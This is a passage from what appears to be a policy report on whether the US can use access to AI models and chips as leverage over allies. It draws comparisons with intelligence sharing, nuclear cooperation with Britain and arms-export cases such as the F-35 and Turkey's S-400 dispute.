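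Singapore has asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said officials were still discussing the scope of the US chip export restrictions with Washington (Ng, 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*). The government also said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). The restrictions have not stopped Singapore from working with American laboratories. In October, Anthropic opened an office there and agreed to hold technical exchanges with the country's AI safety institutions.

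### What China offers

By contrast, Chinese laboratories have released many strong models as open weights, often under licences that allow almost any use. DeepSeek published its R1 model under such a licence in January 2025, and Alibaba has done the same with much of its Qwen family. A foreign ministry can download these models without signing an agreement, and Beijing cannot later withdraw them to gain leverage.

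Beijing can still benefit from open-weight models. Foreign developers who build on them may later buy Chinese cloud services or chips, and the models can carry Chinese censorship abroad. They also give American allies a better alternative to US systems, which weakens American leverage without harming China's diplomatic relations. However, China could withhold future models, and Alibaba has already withheld the weights of some flagship models, such as Qwen3-Max.

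Chinese infrastructure offers are closer to the American ones. The remote access Huawei offered in the UAE would have left the better chips in China, where the company or the Chinese government could switch them off. Huawei had won little business there by mid-2025, and the available accounts of its offer include no political conditions.

### Documented and inferred bargains

The table compares the arrangements by what the US asked for and how good the evidence is that it was a condition of access.

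| Arrangement | Asked in return | Result | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Alignment on export controls, clean energy and technology security | Withdrawn before it applied | Published rule |
| UAE, May 2025 | Matching data centre investment; protection against diversion | Licences from October 2025 | Both governments' statements; chip numbers from unnamed sources |
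| EU, August 2025 | $40 billion of chip purchases; US-style security requirements | A statement of intentions | Joint statement |
| Britain, September 2025 | Progress on a trade agreement | Reported pause in December 2025 | The memorandum; reasons for the pause from press reports |
| Saudi Arabia, November 2025 | Security and reporting; possibly investment | Up to 35,000 chips approved | Security conditions published; investment inferred from timing |
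| Pax Silica, June 2026 | Joining a supply-chain group | European governments joined | None beyond timing |
| Malaysia, late 2026 | Chips made by American firms to go only to the US | Malaysia willing to accept | Anwar's statement; no stated link to licences |

The UAE deal is the best-documented bargain that both sides have begun to carry out. The table shows no ally making a concession to get a restricted model. Chips have so far given the US more leverage than models, partly because it already had a licensing system for them and partly because buyers want very large quantities over several years. Officials can approve some chips, see whether the investment arrives, and then decide on the next batch. Approving chips in batches also gets around their main weakness as a bargaining tool, which is that they keep working after delivery even if relations sour.

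Access to models is easier to use as a threat than access to chips, because the supplier can switch off hosted models within hours. But American officials have had less chance to bargain over models, since the laboratories normally choose their own customers. If the White House now approves the lists of organisations that can use the strongest cyber models, as CNBC's sources say, it could release access to allies in stages, much as it has released chips to the UAE.

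## What does the sharing of intelligence and nuclear secrets among allies show?

The United States shared intercepted communications and nuclear weapons secrets with allies long before it sold them AI chips. Both arrangements grew out of wartime work with Britain. In March 1946 the two governments agreed to keep exchanging nearly all their signals intelligence, which comes from intercepting and decoding communications. Five months later, a new American law barred officials from sharing nuclear weapons secrets with any foreign country. Britain kept receiving the intelligence but did not regain access to the nuclear secrets until 1958.

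### How the Five Eyes share intelligence

The 1946 UKUSA agreement is the foundation of the Five Eyes. Canada joined in 1948 and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to the National Security Agency (NSA) release *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, are the two largest partners.

Each Five Eyes partner passes on what it collects unless it has excluded a subject. *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance* (Kim and Perlin, 2019) explains that an appendix to the 1955 version of the UKUSA agreement commits the partners to exchange raw intercepts and finished reports "continuously, currently and without request". When the NSA reviewed the exchange in 1993, its officials thought listing everything they shared with Britain would take too many working hours, so they decided to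 list what they did not share.

The partners also divide up the work. *International Partnerships* (2023), a report by the UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, describes satellite image analysts in England handing a task to colleagues in the US and Canada at the end of the day, who then pass it to Australia and New Zealand. Each country can also leave some regions and subjects to the others. This saves money but makes it harder to manage alone, because a listening post or network of agents built for one target is of little use against another.

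Originator control is the rule that whoever supplies intelligence decides who else may see it. A British agency that receives an American report may not pass it on, or even reveal that it has the report, without American permission. The rule protects sources and stops a service from mistaking a second copy of one report for independent confirmation. *Surveillance by intelligence services*, by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, discusses how the rule hinders democratic oversight, since the bodies that supervise an agency may count as outsiders too. The supplier cannot take back a report once someone has read it, so its only real sanction is to share less in future.

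The exchange is very uneven. Britain's Defence Intelligence gets about half of its source material from the US, and GCHQ told the parliamentary committee that it could not operate in some areas without the Americans. GCHQ also said that its reports reach the president's daily briefing almost every day. British agencies have an interest in stressing their importance, but American records partly support them. According to a 1997 NSA paper written for President Clinton, some GCHQ activities or facilities (the noun is redacted) existed only to meet NSA requests. New Zealand is a full member even though GCHQ says it adds little to the common pool of signals intelligence.

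Walsh (2007), in *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing*, explains why states enter such unequal arrangements. Each side fears that the other will leak shared intelligence, or distort or withhold its own, and secrecy makes this cheating hard to detect. A hierarchy reduces the danger. The stronger state sets the rules, pays much of the cost and puts its own staff inside the weaker state's agencies. The weaker state gets intelligence, money or protection that it could not get otherwise.

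West Germany accepted an extreme form of American supervision. Until the mid-1950s the CIA financed the organisation that became the West German foreign intelligence service, placed officers in each of its departments and insisted on knowing who worked there. Britain was supervised less closely because American officials trusted its aims. The US also made itself vulnerable by relying on British work, which Walsh sees as a way for the stronger state to show that it will not exploit its position. Walsh later developed the argument in *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing*. Webb, who reviewed the book for a CIA journal, found its emphasis on what states gain somewhat reassuring, because it implies that sharing can survive a loss of trust.

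### New Zealand, 1985

In February 1985 New Zealand's Labour government refused a visit by an American destroyer, the USS *Buchanan*. The government had promised to keep nuclear weapons out of the country's ports, and the US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that a ship carried them. Washington wanted New Zealand to accept visits on those terms, partly because it feared that other allies would copy the ban. The United States cancelled joint exercises, cut off much of the intelligence it had been supplying, and in August 1986 suspended its promise to defend New Zealand.

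New Zealand kept the ban. Parliament wrote it into law in 1987, and the law is still in force. Leaked American diplomatic cables indicate that full intelligence cooperation resumed in 2009, after New Zealand had sent troops to Afghanistan. The US had therefore withheld intelligence for more than twenty years without getting what it asked for.

The cut also seems to have been incomplete, because New Zealand's signals agency kept working within UKUSA. David Lange, then prime minister, later wrote that he had not known how far his country was committed to an integrated electronic network until he read a book about it. He could not have greatly feared losing the parts of that arrangement that his officials had not told him about.

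### Binyam Mohamed and Huawei

In 2010 the Court of Appeal in London published seven paragraphs, drawn from American intelligence, about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the US had held at Guantánamo Bay. The British government had opposed publication, but it still broke originator control. The parliamentary committee says the relationship with the US was badly damaged, but its report blacks out the details. Britain repaired the damage by promising to change the law, and since 2013 courts have been unable to order this kind of disclosure.

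The committee compared this with 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a huge number of secret documents. The leak caused a severe dip in British intelligence output, yet Britain stood by the US. Britain, the weaker partner, changed its law over seven paragraphs, but the US faced no comparable penalty for a much larger breach.

American officials had less success when they used intelligence sharing to influence allies' decisions about telephone networks. In March 2019 the US ambassador in Berlin, Richard Grenell, warned the German government in a letter that the US might share less intelligence if Germany let Huawei build its 5G networks. He repeated the threat publicly in February 2020, by which time Britain had decided to allow Huawei a limited role. Germany and its network operators did not agree on a timetable for removing Chinese parts until 2024.

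Britain reversed its decision in July 2020 and told its operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by 2027. Pressure from Conservative members of Parliament contributed, but ministers cited a US export control from that May, which cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. British security officials said they could no longer vouch for equipment built with replacement parts. In November 2020 GCHQ told the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament that the dispute had not affected the scale or quality of its cooperation with the NSA. If the United States had carried out its threat, it would have lost British intelligence, and officials in London probably knew that.

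### Ukraine, March 2025

The US stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine in early March 2025, days after President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled in front of cameras at the White House. It had already paused weapons deliveries. The national security adviser, Mike Waltz, said that Trump would consider ending the pause if Ukraine moved towards peace negotiations. British newspapers reported that Washington had also told allies not to pass American material to Kyiv. Originator control entitled it to do so. On March 11 Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the US lifted both pauses the same day.

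This was the quickest success for a supplier in any of these cases. Ukraine was at war and relied on American warnings and targeting information, so even a week without them was dangerous. However, the pause in weapons deliveries makes it impossible to say how much the intelligence cut achieved alone. Ukraine's concession also committed it to fairly little, because the ceasefire needed Russia's agreement, which Russia did not give.

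The interruption succeeded, but it reduced trust in the US. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) reports that cooperation with Ukraine has since improved, but argues that Ukraine and its partners now know the cooperation can stop at any time. In January 2026 President Macron said that France was providing two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence. That figure is hard to check, and France has an interest in advertising its role, but it is consistent with Ukraine looking for another supplier after the interruption.

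### Britain and the drug boats, 2025

A junior partner can also withhold intelligence, as Britain reportedly did in the Caribbean. Britain, which has several territories there, had for years helped the US Coast Guard find boats suspected of carrying drugs, so that it could stop them and arrest the crews. In September 2025 the US military began destroying such boats and killing the people on board. CNN reported in November that Britain had stopped sharing information on suspected boats more than a month earlier, because officials thought the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit. The Atlantic Council mentions reports that Canada did the same. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the story about Britain false.

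Legal commentators cited by Just Security thought the allies had acted sensibly, since a state that knowingly helps with an unlawful strike may itself break the law. Washington Monthly (2025) disagreed, arguing that democracies harm themselves with such suspensions because their rivals share intelligence without these scruples. That objection underrates the legal risk, which British officials faced regardless of what Russia or China did.

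Britain does not seem to have asked for anything in return, and the strikes continued. If the reports are right, Britain was protecting itself from liability and had little hope of changing American policy. It could stop one stream of intelligence without a general breakdown in cooperation because the partners share so much else.

### The nuclear case

Britain began the Second World War ahead in nuclear research. In 1940 two refugee physicists at Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235. A British committee's report the next year helped convince the Americans that a bomb was feasible. When President Roosevelt proposed a joint effort in late 1941, Britain responded coolly. A year later the American project was much larger, and American officials began to restrict what they shared with Britain.

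Churchill regained Britain's access through the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Each country promised not to use the bomb against third parties, or share information with them, without the other's consent. Britain let the US president decide what commercial benefits it would get from nuclear power after the war. British scientists then joined the Los Alamos laboratory that built the bomb. In 1944 Roosevelt promised Churchill that full cooperation would continue after the war, but he died in April 1945 and American officials could not find their copy of the promise.

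Congress knew nothing of these secret agreements when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The law, called the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it, banned the sharing of information on nuclear weapons and materials with any foreign country. McMahon later told Churchill there would have been no such act if senators had seen the wartime agreement. The ban was protective denial, because Congress wanted to keep nuclear information secret and was not asking Britain for anything.

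In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, had argued for it after an unpleasant conversation with his American counterpart, saying he did not want any successor to be spoken to that way. The British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos took home much of what they had learned, which the American law could not undo.

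Denial did bring the US some gains. When senior senators learned in 1947 that Britain had a veto over the use of American atomic bombs, they wanted the veto removed before they approved more economic aid. The US was also short of uranium, and Britain had a right to half of the ore from the Belgian Congo. In January 1948, Britain agreed to give up its veto and let the US have the Congo ore for two years. In return it got information in nine areas, none of which covered how to make a weapon. The veto was a large concession for so little, and Britain made it when it badly needed American money.

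Talks on closer cooperation resumed in 1949, after the first Soviet test, but collapsed in February 1950, when police in London arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and spied for the Soviet Union. Britain exploded its own bomb off Western Australia on October 3, 1952, but this did not win it access to American nuclear secrets. The US tested a far more powerful hydrogen device four weeks later, which put Britain behind again, and a revised American law in 1954 let allies learn little more than the external features of weapons, such as their size and weight.

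The change came after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on October 4, 1957. Three weeks later President Eisenhower promised the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that he would ask Congress to amend the law. Britain's first fully successful hydrogen bomb test came after that promise, on November 8, although Britain had publicly claimed a success in May. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which Macmillan called "the Great Prize", on July 3, 1958, and it took effect a month later. It lets them exchange weapons designs, nuclear materials and submarine reactor technology.

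Sputnik explains the timing of the 1958 agreement between the United States and Britain better than any British achievement does. But Congress allowed weapons designs to be shared only with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons by itself. Only Britain met that condition in 1958, and it would not have done so without its 1952 bomb. Building a bomb was not enough on its own, since France tested one in 1960 and did not get a comparable agreement. American officials distrusted French security and disliked President de Gaulle's independent policy.

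Britain therefore needed independent nuclear ability to regain access, but it also needed American trust and a common threat that made its help valuable. After regaining access, Britain kept its own weapons laboratory but replaced several of its warhead designs with American ones, which shows that an ally's independent ability can shrink once it has helped secure access.

### The five conditions in both cases

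The conditions for leverage set out earlier explain why the US succeeded with some of these partners and failed with others.

| Condition | Intelligence | Nuclear secrets, 1946–1958 |
|---|---|---|
| No good substitute | True for Ukraine in March 2025 and for Britain in some areas | True at first, less so each year after 1947 |
| The ally needs the capability | Urgent for Ukraine; much less so for New Zealand | Britain thought a bomb essential to its standing |
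| Quick and selective withdrawal | Easy with Ukraine, hard where staff and systems are shared | One law ended official sharing, but not what British scientists already knew |
| The supplier can bear the cost | Cheap against New Zealand, expensive against Britain | Cheap until Sputnik made allied help more valuable |
| Clear demand that restores access | Clear to New Zealand and Ukraine; vaguer over Huawei | None in the McMahon Act itself |

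New Zealand understood the demand and still refused, because it faced no urgent threat and the ban was popular at home. Britain depended on American intelligence far more than New Zealand did, but the US could not punish it without significant harm to itself. Binyam Mohamed's case went differently because the demand concerned the security of the shared material. Britain could meet it without giving up any wider policy, and it needed to protect the same kind of secret itself. A government can accept a rule about handling secrets much more easily than it can let the ally supplying its intelligence choose its telephone equipment.

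These cases suggest that need and timing matter more than general dependence, though five intelligence disputes are too few to establish a rule. They also suggest that the stronger partner has the least leverage when it needs what the weaker one supplies. The US could do without New Zealand's contribution for years, but not without GCHQ's.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI models differ from these secrets because companies own them, not governments. The White House only had to instruct its own agencies to cut off intelligence to Ukraine, but in June 2026 it had to act through Anthropic. A company can lobby against an order or challenge it in court, and it has a commercial reason to restore service. It can also refuse access to an ally that the White House would willingly admit.

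When the US government paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine in 2025, it also suspended Ukrainian accounts on a service that supplied satellite images taken by Maxar, an American company. It could do this easily because it bought the images from Maxar and ran the service itself. The government is not an intermediary between Anthropic and a European bank, and would become one only if it took control of the list of approved users.

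Most allies also have nothing like GCHQ to offer in return for access to a model. They pay for it, but Anthropic or OpenAI would survive losing a few foreign ministries as customers. Britain is the main exception, because its AI Security Institute finds weaknesses in models that the laboratories and the US government want to know about. Few other allies could make an American official hesitate before cutting them off, so their position is closer to New Zealand's than to Britain's.

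Hosted access also needs less trust than intelligence sharing. An agency that hands over a report must trust the recipient to protect it, which is why the Five Eyes have admitted no new member since 1956. A laboratory that hosts a model for an ally takes much less risk, because it can close the account. That should make it easier to admit new partners, but it also gives the supplier less reason to accept the mutual dependence that has protected Britain. Sharing weights would be closer to the nuclear case, where the US could not take back what it had already taught.

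Nuclear secrets kept their value for years, so the information Britain received in 1958 was still worth having. A restricted model may have a successor within months, as Mythos 5 did by the time ENISA received it. An ally that is shut out briefly loses little once it can use newer models, but one that tries to build its own has to catch up with a technology that advances much faster than the hydrogen bomb did. It can also buy access to other companies' models or download published ones, whereas Britain in 1946 had no comparable way to obtain bomb designs.

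## What do arms transfers show?

Arms exports resemble access to AI models more closely than intelligence sharing does, because private companies make the product and the US government decides which foreigners may have it. Washington has also used arms sales to influence other governments since the early Cold War, often enough for researchers to study the attempts statistically.

### Control after the sale

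The US sells weapons abroad in two ways. In a Foreign Military Sale, the government sells the weapon to another state. The State Department approves the policy and the Defense Department carries out the sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2025). In a commercial sale, the manufacturer sells directly to the foreign buyer but needs a State Department licence. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 covers both. The licensing rules, called the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), include a public list of the weapons, parts and technical data that need permission.

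The administration must notify Congress before concluding a large arms sale. In 2019 the thresholds were $14 million for major equipment and $50 million for other military goods and services, and Congress got 30 days' notice, according to USNI News' *Report to Congress on Foreign Arms Sales* (2019). The period is 15 days for NATO members and a few other close allies. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024) notes that Congress can pass a law to block or change a sale at any time until delivery. As of 2025 it had never stopped a sale with a formal resolution of disapproval, partly because the president can veto one. Senior members of the foreign affairs committees have more influence before the formal notice, because administrations usually wait for their agreement before sending it.

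Buyers also accept end-use conditions. They may use the weapons only for purposes such as self-defence and internal security, and they need American consent before passing them to anyone else. The consent rule also covers products that other countries make with American parts. In 1977 the Carter administration used it to stop Israel from selling Ecuador its Kfir fighter, which had an American engine.

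US officials check on foreign buyers through two programmes, Golden Sentry for government sales and Blue Lantern for commercial ones. Inspectors may have to travel to a foreign base to count missiles, whereas an AI laboratory can check its own records of how a customer used a hosted model.

### Spare parts, updates and the "kill switch"

Modern weapons also need continuing support from the country that made them, which gives the supplier leverage that does not depend on the buyer's promises. The clearest example is the F-35, a stealth fighter made by Lockheed Martin, which has 19 foreign partners and customers. Many of its electronic components are sealed and have to go back to approved facilities for repair. The aircraft also depends on a cloud-based network, ALIS (now being replaced by ODIN), for maintenance, software updates and mission data files. It uses these files, which describe enemy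 air defences, to plan the route on which radar is least likely to detect it. Specialists in the United States prepare the files for most foreign operators.

In March 2025, after the US paused aid to Ukraine, newspapers in several European countries asked whether Washington could disable allied F-35s remotely. The Belgian chief of defence and the Swiss defence ministry denied it, and the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said there was no kill switch (Breaking Defense, *No, there's no 'kill switch'*, 2025). There is no evidence that the office was wrong, but the US could do much the same damage by withdrawing support. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that jets without updates could still fly but that enemy air defences would be much more likely to shoot them down.

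Nobody knows exactly how long an F-35 fleet would last if it were cut off from supplies and updates. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* argues that it would quickly become unusable, while The Aviationist's *No, You Can't Just 'Jailbreak' the F-35* (2026) predicts a gradual loss of capability, as with a phone that no longer gets updates. Supply is already a weak point. *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (Scanlon, 2026) reports on an audit for Congress, which found that the share of F-35s able to perform all their missions fell to 25% in fiscal 2025.

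In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, said without giving details that an owner could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone. The Aviationist doubts this because the aircraft probably accepts only software with the right cryptographic signature. Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, adds that cracking the software would not supply spare parts and might well prompt the US to stop sending them. Tuinman also said that an F-35 without updates would still be better than other fighters, which is a reasonable argument for owning one despite the risk of losing US support.

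An ally that loses a hosted AI model has much less to fall back on.

| What the ally uses | What the supplier can withdraw | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| F-35 | Parts, repairs, updates, mission data | The aircraft flies for a time but becomes less effective |
| Military satellite link | The connection, or some uses of it | The ally loses that use immediately |
| Hosted AI model | All use of the model | Work stops within hours unless the ally has another model |
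| Open-weight AI model | Future versions only | The ally's copy keeps working |

The satellite link in the table is Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink internet service, which Ukraine uses to guide some of its drones. In October 2026 drones that used it stopped working above 160 kilometres per hour, about half the previous speed of some of Ukraine's most-used models. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reported that the cap was still in place more than a month later. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, said that use of Starshield was up to the US government. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the government was behind this particular order. But President Volodymyr Zelensky said SpaceX had denied that there were any restrictions and blamed a technical problem.

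The Starshield case shows that a supplier can weaken a service without ending it, and that the user may then struggle to tell who did so or why. A laboratory or government could limit a hosted model in the same way, for example by lowering an ally's usage limit, whereas an ally can at least inspect an aircraft that has been delivered to it.

Britain saw the risk of dependence long before the 2025 debate. It was the largest foreign contributor to developing the F-35, and in March 2006 its procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told a US Senate committee that Britain would not buy the aircraft unless it could operate and upgrade it independently. American assurances persuaded him to sign the next agreement that December. But the aviation writer Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ, says that Britain renewed a request for its own reprogramming laboratory in 2006 and that the US definitively refused in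 2009. British mission data now come from a centre in the United States funded by the countries it serves, and American policy forbids those countries to run independent tests outside the United States.

Israel got better terms for the F-35 than Britain did. It is the only operator known to have won the right to fly the jets outside the American network, install its own software and do its heaviest maintenance independently, although it still needs parts from abroad. The US was therefore refusing Britain something it could technically provide. Britain's threat to walk away was also hard to believe, because it was designing new aircraft carriers around the F-35 and had no comparable aircraft to buy instead.

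### Do arms buy influence?

Sislin (1994), in *Arms as Influence*, compiled 191 US attempts between 1950 and 1992 to change a recipient's behaviour through arms exports. He classified each attempt as a success or a failure and tested sixteen possible explanations with logit analysis, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of success. Attempts were more likely to succeed when the US offered promises or rewards, when it wanted a change in foreign policy, when the recipient had a civilian government and when the US supplied a larger share of the recipient's arms. They also succeeded more often in the first half of the Cold War, when the US was generally more powerful.

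The finding about the American share of a country's arms fits the theory that buyers with few substitutes concede more. The finding about foreign policy is less encouraging for anyone hoping to trade AI access for changes to digital taxes or online regulation, which are domestic matters. However, the countries studied were Cold War clients, and, as in Drezner's cases, the US presumably made demands where it expected to succeed.

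Krause (1991), in *Military statecraft: power and influence in Soviet and American arms transfer relationships*, criticised this kind of research for treating influence as one thing. He separated bargaining power, which wins a particular concession, from structural and hegemonic power, which affect the choices open to a client and how its leaders see their interests. Sislin's data cover only bargaining power. They would miss, for example, an air force that may agree with Americans about many things after training with them for thirty years, without anyone having demanded it.

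More recent research has looked for influence in voting at the United Nations. A study published by the academic network PONARS Eurasia analysed two General Assembly votes on Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On March 2, 2022, 141 states voted to condemn the invasion, 5 voted against and 35 abstained. On April 7, 93 voted to suspend Russia from the Human Rights Council, 24 voted against and 58 abstained. The study concludes that Russian arms sales, aid and propaganda influenced countries' positions. The political science site Good Authority similarly found that, in a 2023 vote, countries that got more arms from Russia than from the US were much less likely to support Ukraine.

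The pattern is real, but arms may not have caused much of it, because governments already friendly with Moscow are more likely to buy its weapons. India, which abstained, has bought Russian weapons for decades partly because the two countries were friendly. It also needs Russian parts to keep those weapons working, so friendship and dependence probably both contributed to its abstention.

Recipients can also influence their suppliers. *Arms for influence?* (Spindel, 2023) uses cases of US arms sales to argue that junior partners often constrain the stronger state and are particularly good at getting more resources from it. Spindel calls the method "loyalty coercion" because it depends more on rhetoric and symbols than on material strength. A supplier that has called a country a vital ally finds it awkward to refuse that country's next request.

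American officials also worry that a buyer they refuse will turn to a rival. The Institute for Global Affairs' *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?* (2026) argues that this fear stops Washington from attaching conditions to military aid, even though research finds that aid with conditions influences partners best. That finding is compatible with Sislin's result on rewards, since a condition on aid that has not yet arrived works much like a promise. During the Cold War, a junior partner had few other protectors and risked abandonment if it refused. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* examines whether refused buyers actually switch. Replacing a main supplier is slow and expensive because it requires new training, parts and munitions. A government can more easily buy one system elsewhere, as Turkey did.

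### Turkey and the F-35

Turkey joined the development of the F-35 in 2002 and planned to buy as many as 100. Its companies made more than 900 components and did an estimated six to seven per cent of the programme's industrial work, according to *Turkey's F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s* (Newdick, 2026). Turkey also ordered the S-400, a Russian air defence system. American officials feared that using it near the F-35 would help Russia learn about the aircraft, and they told Turkey to choose between the two. The first S-400 parts arrived in July 2019, and the US removed Turkey from the programme within days.

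Turkey had already paid for some aircraft that it never received. ABC News' *Trump says Turkey has agreed to remove Russian defense systems* (2026) reports that President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan puts Turkey's total investment at $1.4 billion. Turkey's place in the supply chain did not protect it, because the Pentagon found other suppliers and had largely ended the Turkish contracts by 2022. Spindel's *Defense offsets and political leverage* argues that only a small group of states with advanced manufacturing can gain lasting power by making parts of the weapons they buy. Turkey had a better claim than most to belong to that group, but the US still judged it replaceable.

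Congress then wrote the demand into Section 1245 of the 2020 defence authorisation act, which bars the transfer of F-35s to Turkey while it possesses the S-400. The administration must certify to Congress that Turkey has met the requirements and then wait before transferring any aircraft. In December 2020 the US also imposed sanctions on Turkey's defence procurement agency under a separate law.

The dispute may now be close to ending. In July 2026 Trump said he would lift the sanctions (Pamuk and Hayatsever, 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*). On December 1 he announced that Turkey had agreed to get rid of the S-400s. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said the US would first need to verify the transfer. The Turkish defence minister reportedly wants to settle the matter before 2027, but nobody has named a recipient. The Saudi defence minister denied that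 his country was considering taking the missiles (Satam, 2026, *Turkey Could Rejoin F-35 Program After Agreeing to Give Up S-400s*). The State Department told TWZ that its position had not changed.

If Turkey does hand over the missiles, the US will have got what it asked for after more than seven years. The delay hurt both sides. Turkey agreed to buy 20 Eurofighter Typhoons from Europe and developed its own stealth fighter, the Kaan. Yet the first Kaan aircraft use American engines, which need American export approval, so the US partly controls even Turkey's alternative. Trump's friendship with Erdoğan probably also contributed to the agreement, and the sanctions make it hard to isolate the effect of the F-35 ban.

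The US got a faster result with an older aircraft, the F-16. Turkey asked to buy F-16s in 2021, and members of Congress delayed the sale, partly because Turkey was blocking Sweden's entry into NATO. The Turkish parliament approved Sweden's membership on January 23, 2024, and three days later the State Department formally notified Congress of the sale. This clearly meets the test for leverage set out earlier, because the demand was unrelated to the weapon's security and the approval followed almost at once. Turkey gave up little, since it had no lasting quarrel with Sweden's membership and had already won some concessions from Stockholm.

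### Exemptions in return for legal change

The US has also given allies better access after they changed their laws to protect American technology. Canada had been able to import many American defence goods without a licence since the 1950s. In April 1999 the State Department sharply narrowed this exemption because some exporters had sent controlled items through Canada to countries that the US would not have approved. Canadian defence companies and their American suppliers then needed licences for ordinary business.

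The two governments reached an outline agreement in June 2000. Canada changed its law so that companies handling controlled goods had to register with the government and check their employees. The US restored most of the exemption in 2001. Canada gave way within two years because it depended heavily on the American market and could meet the demand without abandoning any important policy. The US also had a reason to settle because the two countries' defence industries were closely connected.

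AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, the UK and the US, followed a similar course. In December 2023 Congress told the State Department to create an ITAR exemption for Australia and Britain if their export controls were comparable to American ones. The department did not certify that they were at its first review in April 2024. Australia had already passed a law that made it an offence to give controlled military technology to some foreign citizens inside Australia without a permit, much like the American deemed-export rule. The department approved both countries in August, and the exemption took effect on September 1, 2024. It applies to approved users and excludes technologies on a published list.

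Australia's universities worried that the new law would make it harder to work with foreign researchers, so the concession had a downside. But Australia knew which law it had to pass and could see afterwards whether the US had kept its side of the deal. There is no public example of an equivalent arrangement for AI, which would let an ally's hospitals or banks use restricted models once its government had adopted stated rules for vetting users and protecting accounts.

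### Products without American parts

Some companies have responded to American controls by designing products without American parts, which they advertise as "ITAR-free". The best early example came from the satellite industry. In 1999 Congress moved commercial satellites onto the munitions list after a scandal over American companies' dealings with Chinese launch providers. The European company now called Thales Alenia Space developed a satellite without ITAR parts and sold it to Chinese customers. American manufacturers complained that the rules were sending business to Europe, and in 2014 the US moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's looser controls.

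Avoiding American parts completely proved difficult. In 2013 the US parts maker Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million penalty in a case involving components for the supposedly ITAR-free satellites.

France had a similar problem in 2018, when an American component in its SCALP cruise missile held up a sale to Egypt. The defence minister, Florence Parly, told parliament that France would reduce its dependence on such parts. The EU has since adopted this aim for defence spending more broadly. Under SAFE, the €150 billion loan scheme it created in May 2025 for joint weapons purchases, at least 65% of a product's component costs must come from the EU or a few associated countries. For the more complex weapons, manufacturers must also be able to change the design without a foreign government's permission.

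There is no reliable count of how many products companies have redesigned in this way. The F-35's order book grew throughout the period. Greece ordered the jets in 2024, and Lockheed expects about 600 to be based in Europe by 2035. Canada began reviewing its planned purchase of nearly 90 in March 2025 and had not finished by February 2026, but it kept its firm contract for 16. Avoiding American parts seems easier for satellites and missiles than for stealth fighters. Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British defence think tank, estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35.

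### When suppliers act together

A single supplier's refusal means little if another country will make the sale. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which the G7 countries founded in 1987, is meant to address this problem. Its 35 members apply a common published list of controlled items through their own laws. They have agreed to a strong presumption against exporting the most dangerous items, mainly missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. If one member refuses an export, the others should consult it before making essentially the same sale.

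The Missile Technology Control Regime is not a treaty and cannot punish members who break its rules. It helped persuade Argentina to abandon its Condor II ballistic missile project, and Argentina joined in 1993. It could not stop North Korea, which never joined, from selling missiles to Iran and others. Washington would need a similar agreement to stop AI laboratories elsewhere, above all in China, from offering the same capabilities as American ones, but not to coordinate American laboratories, which are all subject to one government.

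### What AI access lacks

The five conditions for leverage explain much of this history. Turkey had no close substitute for the F-35, understood what the US wanted and saw the US carry out its threat selectively. But it already had a large fleet of F-16s and could wait, so although the ban hurt, it was not urgent. Canada and Australia conceded sooner because the demands were clear and easy enough to meet. Britain needed the F-35 for its carriers and accepted more dependence than it had wanted. In each case, the buyer could find out what the rules were, who had made them and what complying would involve, whereas allies could not in June 2026.

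The published lists are most useful for planning. A French missile company can check whether a component is on the munitions list before designing it into a missile, but nobody could have looked up whether foreigners would be able to use Fable 5 three days after its release. The lists can be long and badly drafted, but they change through published rules.

Notice to Congress also gives foreign governments a warning, since most notices are public, and allies can lobby the members who review them. AI models age quickly, so a 30-day wait before each grant of access would be long. Requiring notice before cutting off an ally would be more practical, with an exception for emergencies.

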